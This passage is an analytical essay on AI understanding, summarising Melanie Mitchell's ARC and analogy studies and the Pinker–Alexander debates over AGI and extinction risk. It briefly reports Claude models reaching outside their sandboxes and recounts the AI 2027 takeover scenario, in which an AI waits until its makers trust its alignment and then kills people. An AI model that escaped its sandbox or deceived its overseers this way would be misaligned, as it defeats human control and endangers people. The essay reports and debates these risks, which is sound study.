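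### Concepts and shortcuts

Mitchell uses "concept" to mean a mental model of some part of the world, including what causes what. A child with the concept of a container expects water to stay in a cup and run out of a sieve, and can apply the idea to a bucket she has never seen. Abstraction is forming a concept from particular cases that also covers new ones. Analogy is using the concept to recognize that two different-looking situations have the same structure. Mitchell and Krakauer compared the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy, which went from Ptolemy's elaborate system of circles to Newton's short causal account of gravity.

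A machine can sometimes pass a test of understanding without having the concept, which researchers call shortcut learning. In one test, a model read an argument that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fit the argument. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. But researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

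Mitchell and Krakauer worried that much larger models could find shortcuts too subtle for any person to notice. They wrote that any test might contain patterns that allowed a nearly perfect score without humanlike understanding. Taken literally, this would mean that no score could prove them wrong. Researchers can test the idea only by changing the questions in ways that would defeat a shortcut or by looking at how a model got its answers, and Mitchell's group later did both.

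### ConceptARC

In most of these experiments, the group used puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and shapes, which people are born with or learn very early. Chollet left out language and facts so that a machine would gain little from having memorized text.

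Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that one right answer shows little, because the solver may have found a rule that happened to work. They wrote ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per puzzle, or 480 grids in total. One puzzle about sameness requires the solver to keep only the objects that have the same shape, and another requires keeping only the lines that run in the same direction. A solver who has the concept of sameness should be able to solve both.

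People got 91 percent of the test grids right, the program that had won a 2020 ARC competition got 52 percent, and GPT-4 got 25 percent. All had three attempts at each grid. People's accuracy ranged from 83 to 97 percent across the 16 concepts, while GPT-4's never exceeded 33 percent. The researchers had excluded 67 of their 482 participants, mostly for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. This was reasonable, since paid volunteers could finish sooner by pretending to fail, but it means the human score covers only people who were trying.

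The comparison had two other weaknesses. GPT-4 had received very brief instructions, and it had read each grid as rows of numbers, whereas people saw colored pictures. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) tried to correct both in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. With fuller instructions and a solved example, GPT-4 reached 33 percent. They then gave pictures of the 48 simplest grids to GPT-4V, a version that accepts images. It solved 25 percent at best, compared with 69 percent for GPT-4 with text and 95 percent for people. However, GPT-4V could not consistently turn a picture of a grid into text, so it may have misread the puzzles, which makes its score weak evidence about its ability to reason.

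### Scrambled alphabets

Mitchell had worked on getting computers to make analogies since her doctoral research with Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter invented puzzles in which a solver sees one string of letters change and must change another string in the same way. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

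GPT-3 had read the ordinary alphabet countless times, so it might have been repeating familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this with an invented alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with 263 people and three GPT models. In one of their alphabets, b and u have traded places, so that it begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. A puzzle in this alphabet works as follows:

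1. The solver sees a u c d change into a u c e.
2. Only the last letter has changed, from d to e, which is the next letter in this alphabet. The rule is to replace the last letter with the one after it.
3. The solver must now change q r s t in the same way.
4. In this alphabet b comes after t, so the answer is q r s b. A solver who fell back on the ordinary alphabet would write q r s u.

Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75 percent of simple puzzles like this one, GPT-3 solved 49 percent and GPT-4 solved 45 percent. As the alphabet became less familiar, people's scores stayed about the same, but the models' scores fell sharply, especially when symbols replaced the letters.

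Lewis and Mitchell found a large human advantage only on the simplest puzzles. When they added complications, such as reversing the second string or doubling its letters, people struggled too. With one complication, people's accuracy fell to 36 percent and GPT-4's to 27 percent. With three, the figures were 26 percent and 20 percent.

Lewis and Mitchell found similar weaknesses in other kinds of analogy. In one test, GPT-4 and people had to fill in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When the blank was in the usual bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81 percent and people scored 72 percent. When the researchers moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4 fell to 48 percent and people rose to 77 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either score. Because GPT-4 had trouble with some changes but not others, it is hard to defend a blanket statement that it could or could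 not reason by analogy.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models could handle the altered alphabets too. Finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet requires keeping track of positions, and language models of that period were bad at counting. GPT-4 did better when the researchers let it write and run code to count. On this view, Lewis and Mitchell's tests had partly measured counting rather than analogical reasoning.

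Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated some of this by asking the models to name the letter before or after a given one in each alphabet, which the models could usually do. But a puzzle may require several such steps as well as finding the rule, so an occasional slip matters more. The models' failures could have come from losing track of the letters, poor abstraction or both. Wu, Qiu and colleagues, who altered other familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), thought that people might also do worse on unfamiliar versions when short of time, though not necessarily if they had time to check their work.

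Later models largely overcame the problem. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five recent models with a scrambled alphabet in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4 got 99 percent right when the puzzles used neighboring letters and 97 percent when they used every second letter. People in an earlier study got 51.5 percent right on the second kind. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 got 59 percent on the first kind and 30 percent on the second. The researchers used only one scrambled alphabet, but GPT-5.4's result shows that the weakness Lewis and Mitchell found was not a permanent limit of language models.

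### ARC scores from 2020 to 2026

Machines also got much better at Chollet's puzzles. The best program in the 2020 competition solved 21 percent of the hidden puzzles, and in 2023 language models solved about 10 to 12 percent of the puzzles researchers gave them. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85 percent, but the best entry scored about 54 percent. OpenAI's o3, which was not eligible for the prize, then scored 88 percent on a different set of 100 puzzles. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". In one large study, people averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set.

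Chollet and colleagues responded with ARC-AGI-2, a set of harder puzzles, and renamed the original set ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, followed in March 2026. The table's early scores for the two newer tests come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The later scores come from two November 2026 posts by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

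| Test | Date | Solver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winning competition program | 21% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition program | About 54% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | End of 2024 | OpenAI's o3, before release | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
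| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

These scores are very hard to reconcile with a claim that language models can't solve unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't show how the models solve them. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a result can depend heavily on the software around the model.

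In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) introduced his March interview with Mitchell by saying they had discussed an AI test they both used to like and now had "mixed feelings about". He did not name the test there, but ARC is the obvious candidate. Mitchell had by then found a reason to distrust high ARC scores.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

In 2025 Mitchell's group returned to ConceptARC to test the reasoning models o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the group asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid. They then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong.

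In one puzzle, the intended answer was the color in the middle of a row. Claude instead took the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the researchers had turned colors into numbers. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size and then by color number and removing the first two. That rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

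The models read the puzzles as text and could run code, while people saw pictures. Each model had one attempt. The human results come from the 2023 study, which allowed three attempts, but the table counts only the first.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
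| People | 73% | About 7% |

People's score is lower than the 91 percent reported in 2023 largely because that figure counted all three attempts. On correct answers alone, o3 had caught up with people. The gap in rules is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those had been shortcuts, people's share of shortcuts would have been about 26 percent, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but a study that collected clearer explanations from people would make the comparison much stronger.

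With pictures, the models were often better at finding the rule than at producing the answer. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5 percent of the grids but completed only 5.8 percent correctly, so its score alone would have understated its ability at abstraction. To describe both errors, Mitchell's group borrowed psychology's distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure.

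One objection is that people might also use numerical shortcuts if they had to read grids of numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested this. They answered that others had cited high scores on the numerical version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that these scores did not prove it. This refutes the inference but leaves open whether people and models think so differently.

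The group also replaced the digits in Chollet's puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the usual format during training. Some of the drop might have occurred because the symbols are harder for a model to process. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1, so reliance on the digits cannot explain all of its success.

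### Five uses of the same rule

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test in September 2026. After seeing the examples in an ARC puzzle, a model had to do five things, each in a separate session:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new examples follow the rule
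- invent a new example
- repair an example that breaks the rule
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The three models from American companies got 84 to 89 percent right on the ordinary task, and the two Chinese models got 63 and 73 percent. But the five models passed all five parts on only 21 to 58 percent of these puzzles, and on only 1 to 8 percent of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand. The models often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program.

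A solver who passed each of the five parts 90 percent of the time would pass all five only 59 percent of the time if the errors were independent, so the researchers compared each result with the score that independent errors would produce. The study's human comparison is weaker. The team checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, which is little evidence of how often people would pass all five parts. Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort, and stronger models came out within weeks.

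Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found both inconsistency and real abstraction. Mitchell was not an author, though two of the team work at the Santa Fe Institute. They generated 1,600 new puzzles based on her 16 concepts, with ten test grids each, and gave them to open-weight models. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1 percent of the puzzles, so it seems to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and not for others.

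Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity as it read the examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, tended to produce similar activity even when they looked very different. In comparisons between pairs of puzzles, those with the same operation produced more similar activity 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Controlling for visual similarity barely changed the figure. A model that relied only on surface features would probably not show this pattern. The researchers cautioned that they had not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles.

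### Can shortcuts produce a proof?

The proofs that AI found in 2026 are a harder challenge to Mitchell. A model can get the right answer on a multiple-choice test for a bad reason, but a complete proof includes the reasons. A model also could not have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. The proofs are therefore good evidence of competence in mathematics, whatever process produced them.

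Mitchell discussed an early example in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast interview from the summer of 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. An AI model had solved a long-standing problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points by connecting two branches of mathematics. Mitchell called this creative but compared it to EURISKO, a decades-old program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundreds. Most of the combinations were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new model had followed and how it had recognized the right one.

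That question matters if intelligence means learning efficiently from little experience, as Chollet defines it. By that definition, a system that needs an enormous search to find a proof may be less intelligent than a mathematician who finds it quickly. The question matters less to someone who only wants to know what the system can do. The comparison with EURISKO is also weaker now, because AI systems can use proof checkers to reject their own mistakes.

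Her other reply was that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. AI researchers have long observed that things people find hard are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but that did not lead to machines that could do everything else. Mitchell pointed out that many questions in biology and even physics are ones nobody can formulate precisely or answer with a proof. She is right that a model's ability to write proofs is weak evidence that it can answer such questions. Deep Blue is a poor comparison, though, because it could only play chess, while the same kind of model that writes proofs also writes programs and answers questions about medicine.

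### How Mitchell would measure machine cognition

Mitchell thinks that AI researchers should learn from psychologists, who have spent a century studying babies and animals that cannot explain their own thinking. She made this the subject of an invited talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025, under the title *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*. In the Quanta interview she listed six principles, which she had also published in AI Magazine:

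1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in anything that speaks fluently.
2. Doubt your own hypothesis, and design control experiments that could prove it wrong.
3. Vary the questions to find out whether an ability is robust.
4. Investigate how the system gets its results instead of treating it as a black box.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the failures, and publish negative results.

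Her favorite illustration is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell described a similar control for an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers removed the diagrams, the system could still answer the questions, because their wording revealed the answers.

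These are ordinary rules of experimental science, and Mitchell said her computer science training had never included a course on them. Applying her second principle to her own 2025 study would mean running a version in which people, like the models, read numbers, so that the difference in format could not explain the difference in rules.

Mitchell also objects to judging AI by separate tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody should train as a radiologist because AI would soon read scans better. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists, although AI could beat doctors on some tests of reading images. A job includes open-ended work that no test covers. The example shows that benchmarks can be bad predictors of employment, but not that the systems fail to understand the images.

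When Quanta Magazine's host asked what would count as evidence that a machine understands, Mitchell gave no single test. She recalled a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types of understanding. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, she said, and then fail strangely when asked about it. She suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding along many such dimensions. *PotARCin* bases its five tests on this idea. She was most hopeful about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because it could show what a system can do and what mistakes it is likely to make.

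### What has changed in her view

Mitchell told Quanta that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. In 2021 she had told the same interviewer that machines could not transfer their skills to anything outside their training. When asked whether this was still true, she said she had been talking about a system for playing Atari games. She said a language model has trained on nearly everything people have written about mathematics, so she no longer knew what "transfer" would mean in that case.

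She has also become less certain that a machine needs a body. In 2023 she stressed that people learn by acting on the world from infancy. In March 2026 she told Riley that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires this, though she thought a body makes learning more efficient.

She did not change her mind about what the models lack. In the same interview, she said that making sense of new situations requires models of the world and the ability to draw analogies, and that she did not think LLMs had "that kind of capacity" yet. GPT-5.4's results on the scrambled alphabets count against her claim about analogies, at least for simple ones. Mitchell also continued to object when researchers called AI systems devious or scheming, and complained that politicians were making policy based on such language.

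Mitchell's standard of proof has become stricter. In 2023 Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that success on varied puzzles about a concept would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept". Two years later o3 did about as well as people on those puzzles, and Mitchell's group replied that accuracy was not enough. Critics could call this moving the goalposts, although Mitchell and Krakauer had warned about shortcuts before any language model did well on ARC, and her group found examples of them in rules that depended on how the colors were numbered. The puzzles had also been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them.

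The stricter standard is reasonable as long as a machine could meet it, and a model could meet the one in *PotARCin* by passing all five parts on new puzzles. If a model did so as reliably as people, Mitchell would have to accept that it had learned the rules or explain what else was missing.

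## Steven Pinker's case against predictions of AI doom

Pinker doubts that there is any such thing as general intelligence for a machine to have, a more basic objection than Mitchell's doubt that language models understand the world as people do. He made his argument in *Enlightenment Now*, and it has remained central to his case against people who expect AI to destroy humanity.

### The 2022 exchange with Scott Aaronson

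In June 2022, while Marcus and Alexander were arguing over GPT-3's mistakes, Pinker wrote an essay about what was at stake. Aaronson (2022) published it on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, with his own response and Pinker's answer. Aaronson, whose usual subject was quantum computing, was about to spend a year at OpenAI studying the theory of AI safety.

Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether larger networks would lead to AGI. He thought the evidence was against people working like GPT-3, which had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak pretty well after three years. He thought the engineering question was probably ill-conceived, because he considered the concept of general intelligence meaningless.

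He suggested defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI would bring "just better and better gadgets". He asked who would care whether the best driving program was also a good babysitter.

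AI companies turned out to care a great deal about building general-purpose models. Training a large model is so expensive that it helps to sell the same one to translators, programmers and students. Specialized systems still do some jobs best, but the most important products of the next four years were general-purpose.

Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence, so he gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of such programs working together, including similar copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Aaronson argued that almost anyone would call that superintelligence, so whether people can build it is a question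 for engineers, not philosophers.

Pinker answered that Einstein was brilliant only at some things. He was less impressive in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker did not see why a machine that gave such advice in seconds would count as superintelligent.

He also doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added detail doubles the number of theories to check, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more details, since doubling ten times multiplies the number by 1,024. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding the promising theories, and the extra speed would come on top of it.

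Pinker's point about experiments is harder to rebut. Particle accelerators and clinical trials do not produce data any faster when scientists think faster. If thinking takes up half the time in a research project, making it a thousand times faster only doubles the speed of the whole project. If thinking takes up 90 percent of the time, the project goes about ten times faster. Mathematicians do not have to wait for experiments, which may be one reason AI's most spectacular results in 2026 were proofs. The argument is weaker against danger from AI than against rapid scientific progress, because a machine can break into a bank or deceive an official without discovering new physics.

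When the two men continued their discussion in July, Aaronson said they mainly disagreed about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. He thought it was, with qualifications, while Pinker firmly disagreed. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker had himself defended *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* statistically measures what the scores have in common.

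In his first essay, Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves. The comparison fits his view that intelligence is a set of mechanisms. But horsepower helps predict which car will win a race, and people who fear superintelligence are mostly making that kind of prediction.

### His remarks after ChatGPT

ChatGPT impressed Pinker but did not change his mind. In *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (Harvard Gazette, February 2023), he said he would not have guessed that statistical patterns in text could produce the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. For 25 years he had opened his introductory psychology course by showing that AI lacked common sense, and he was "terrified" that ChatGPT would make the lecture obsolete. He asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and it replied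 that it had not been told.

He still called the idea of AGI "incoherent", like the idea of a "general machine". When the interviewer asked what would happen if language models became exponentially better, he replied, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." He expected their blunders to become rarer but not to disappear.

When asked what worried him, Pinker said that people who fear a new technology imagine the worst and forget that others will take countermeasures. He said readers would learn to distrust machine-written text, universities would enforce honor codes, and engineers might find ways to watermark or detect it. There is plenty of historical support for this, but people usually develop countermeasures only after someone has worried about the problem.

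In March 2023 Pinker discussed extinction more directly in emails with the political writer Richard Hanania, who had just published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania suggested that arguments over *g* had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence for animals, people and machines. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted one of Pinker's harshest passages, which said that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI. He thought people who feared extinction started with a couple of assumptions and kept adding doubtful steps until their conclusions were far from plausible.

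The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound, so a detailed story can feel likely and still be improbable. If a disaster requires five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. With ten such steps, it is about 11 percent.

However, the same arithmetic can make the total risk larger than the risk from any one story. In 2023, Tegmark described three different routes to extinction. If three independent routes each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27 percent. Pinker's reassurances also depend on several conditions all holding. Companies must test their systems properly, people must notice when something goes wrong, and someone must still be able to switch the machine off.

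### The challenge and the open letters

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate "anywhere, anytime". He accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as claims that people who feared AI did so only because they were male, or were untrustworthy because they led unconventional lives.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. He joked that this was his first challenge to a duel and that he would "delope", or fire his pistol into the ground. He thought that formal debates reduced complex subjects to two sides and rewarded clever put-downs. His side won the only one he had taken part in, on whether humanity's best days lay ahead, but he did not find it edifying. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologized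 for any accidental offense, and denied ever insulting him. But he stood by his claim that most predictions of doom were "preposterous", beginning with the prediction of a machine that turns human bodies into paper clips.

Pinker added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, but he had not always kept the two apart. In the 2023 passage, he called far-fetched reasoning an "occupational hazard" of belonging to a community that prided itself on "raw brainpower", criticizing the people as well as their argument.

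On 6 October Alexander agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He wrote that he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and would have enjoyed reading it back to him and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He then answered Pinker's arguments one by one.

Pinker used those two words as the first heading of a much longer essay on 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). He took the title from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war and began with AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander had helped write the year before.

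In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) reviewed the two men's long pieces in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and gave Pinker the victory by two and a half points to one. She also observed, more seriously, that both men considered AI dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it, but that neither wanted to ban it.

### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Alexander began with Pinker's argument that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. Pinker repeated that an intelligent system is instead a mechanism with strengths and weaknesses, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He had said much the same to the physicist David Deutsch in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public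 Dialogue)*, where he called intelligence "a gadget" that people confuse with magic.

Alexander replied that his argument did not depend on any theory of intelligence. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people.

Alexander then argued that there is good evidence even for the idea Pinker found mystical. Pinker himself had explained the human evidence for *g* in earlier work. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats, and Alexander cited research by Reader, Hager and Laland that found one in primates. The pattern also appears across successive generations of AI models. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without having been trained specifically for those skills.

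This evidence does not show that a language model contains a single thing called intelligence. Each generation had more data, more computing power and better training methods than the last, which would improve many separate mechanisms at once, just as a country's roads, hospitals and universities tend to improve together as it gets richer. But Alexander's forecast doesn't require a single mechanism. If the abilities keep rising together for as long as companies keep spending, he can treat them as one quantity to predict what the next model will do.

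The uneven progress of AI supports Pinker better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan pointed out that models can prove famous theorems and still be unreliable at work that no program can check. AI could therefore be far better than any person at mathematics or hacking for years before it was as good at running a company. It would then make little sense to ask for the date when machines became smarter than people, although such AI could still be dangerous.

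Alexander accepted that progress would level off eventually, but he saw no reason to expect this to happen at the current level or just below the human one. Pinker's point about observation is not such a reason, because people have to learn from observation too. A machine that has read the results of every published experiment already has more observations to work with than any scientist. A machine also does not have to know everything to be dangerous, just as a chess player who sees a few moves further ahead than an opponent wins even when playing far from perfectly.

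Pinker maintained his position in his November essay. Robbins gave him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, an image Pinker had already used with Aaronson, but deducted half a point because Pinker had needed fifty pages.

### What a machine would want, and what it would need

In the exchange with Aaronson, Pinker criticized people who imagined that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discussing the exchange in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thought he had misunderstood them and said he seemed not to know two basic ideas in their field. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence, which Bengio explained before the Munk debate, is the idea that a machine with almost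 any goal has reason to protect itself and gain control of its surroundings.

Pinker accepts something very close to the orthogonality thesis. He told Aaronson that someone must build a goal into a system from outside. The disagreement is about instrumental convergence, which does not require a system to crave anything.

Pinker's claim that someone must build in the goals is also too simple for language models. Engineers reward such a model for some kinds of behavior rather than writing a goal into it, and the training may produce tendencies they did not intend. In 2023 a reader on Hanania's website objected that AI systems were "huge black boxes" whose makers might be unable to specify safe goals or find out what goals the systems had. According to Robbins, Alexander likewise argued in 2026 that a machine can have goals its builders never intended.

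There is now some evidence for this. In Anthropic's tests, some Claude models reached outside their sandboxes. The models may only have been taking the easiest way to finish a job, so these incidents do not reveal a lasting desire for power, but they do show that a machine can overstep its limits without one.

Robbins reports that Pinker also thought people were safer because AI runs on chips and electricity that they produce. Pinker had made a similar point in 2018. Alexander replied that people would themselves hand over power to the machines.

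The AI 2027 scenario that Pinker quoted answers this objection, and may have been written with it in mind. The AI in the story waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and makes everyone richer, while factories and solar panels spread across the prairies and icecaps. It uses biological weapons to kill people only when it no longer needs their help. Even if the story is far-fetched, an AI's dependence on people protects them only while that dependence lasts. Pinker's argument would be stronger if he could show that people would refuse to automate the mines, power stations and chip factories, but companies have strong reasons to automate all of them.

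The two men also argued about whether machines can suffer. By Robbins's account, Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Alexander cited a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model associated with pain, and compared skeptics to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anesthesia. The comparison is a useful warning against confident denial, but those surgeons ignored strong evidence, since babies have nervous systems much like those of adults. The pain vector is weaker evidence, because a model trained on human writing would almost certainly have some internal pattern for such a common word. The question also has little bearing on extinction, since a machine could kill people without feeling anything.

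### Putting a number on doom

Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. To show how large these numbers are, he pointed out that Alexander considered extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". On 27 November, Pinker again discussed where the odds come from in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast (Shermer, 2026).

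The objection is serious. A weather forecaster who often predicts a 30 percent chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record that the forecast was right. Traders set the price of a bet on Rubio, and they lose money when they are wrong, but Alexander would face no penalty for saying one in three when he should have said one in thirty. His higher estimate is also two-thirds larger than his lower one.

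But calling a scenario "preposterous" is also an estimate of its probability, and it is no easier to check than a number. Someone who hears "one in five" at least knows what the speaker means and can compare it with other risks. A rough figure is enough for a government, since one in five and one in three would both justify drastic action. But it does need to know whether the probability is closer to one in five or one in a million, and people can't discuss that without using some kind of number.

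Forecasters can make their estimates more useful by predicting earlier events that others can check, such as when AI systems will be able to run a research project without help. In his September letter, Pinker said bets should be on verifiable predictions, and AI 2027 has many because its story gives dates for events. Even a bet on extinction is possible if the doubter pays first. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance of extinction should be willing to take $75 now and pay back $100 later if people are still alive. Over many years, however, interest would matter more than the difference in opinion.

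Pinker mocked AI 2027 by remarking that 2027, the year its authors had considered most likely, was only about six weeks away. But in the passage he had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. The most likely single year can also be much earlier than the date a forecaster expects. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and each of the next eight years 10 percent, considers 2027 the most likely year but thinks the event will probably come later. Pinker did mention that the authors' median dates were "somewhat longer".

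### AI safety without AI doom

In the exchange with Aaronson, Pinker wrote "I'm all for safety" and listed dangers of AI that he considered real. A system designed to replace workers could cause mass unemployment, one designed to sort people could do so unfairly, and one designed to fool people could help criminals. He expected each danger to need its own "combination of policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do.

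Pinker feared that talented people would waste their efforts on AI safety if they began with a vague idea of intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff". According to the subtitle of his 2026 letter, AI's dangers are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". His November essay is described in its subtitle as explaining the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

By then Pinker was supporting specific safeguards, including liability and payment for harm, according to Robbins. This was a firmer position than in February 2023, when he answered a question about disinformation and lost jobs mainly by predicting that people would adapt. Alexander wanted stricter measures, including limits on computing power. He thought that in the long run, either alignment research would succeed or humanity would need a permanent ban on minds smarter than its own.

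So the two men could support many of the same laws, but they would disagree about a law meant to prevent an unprecedented disaster. Fire codes improved because cities burned and officials studied what had gone wrong. This method works well when harms are frequent and people survive them, as with biased hiring software and most fraud. It would fail for a disaster so large that nobody could learn from it, and Alexander argues that AI might cause one.

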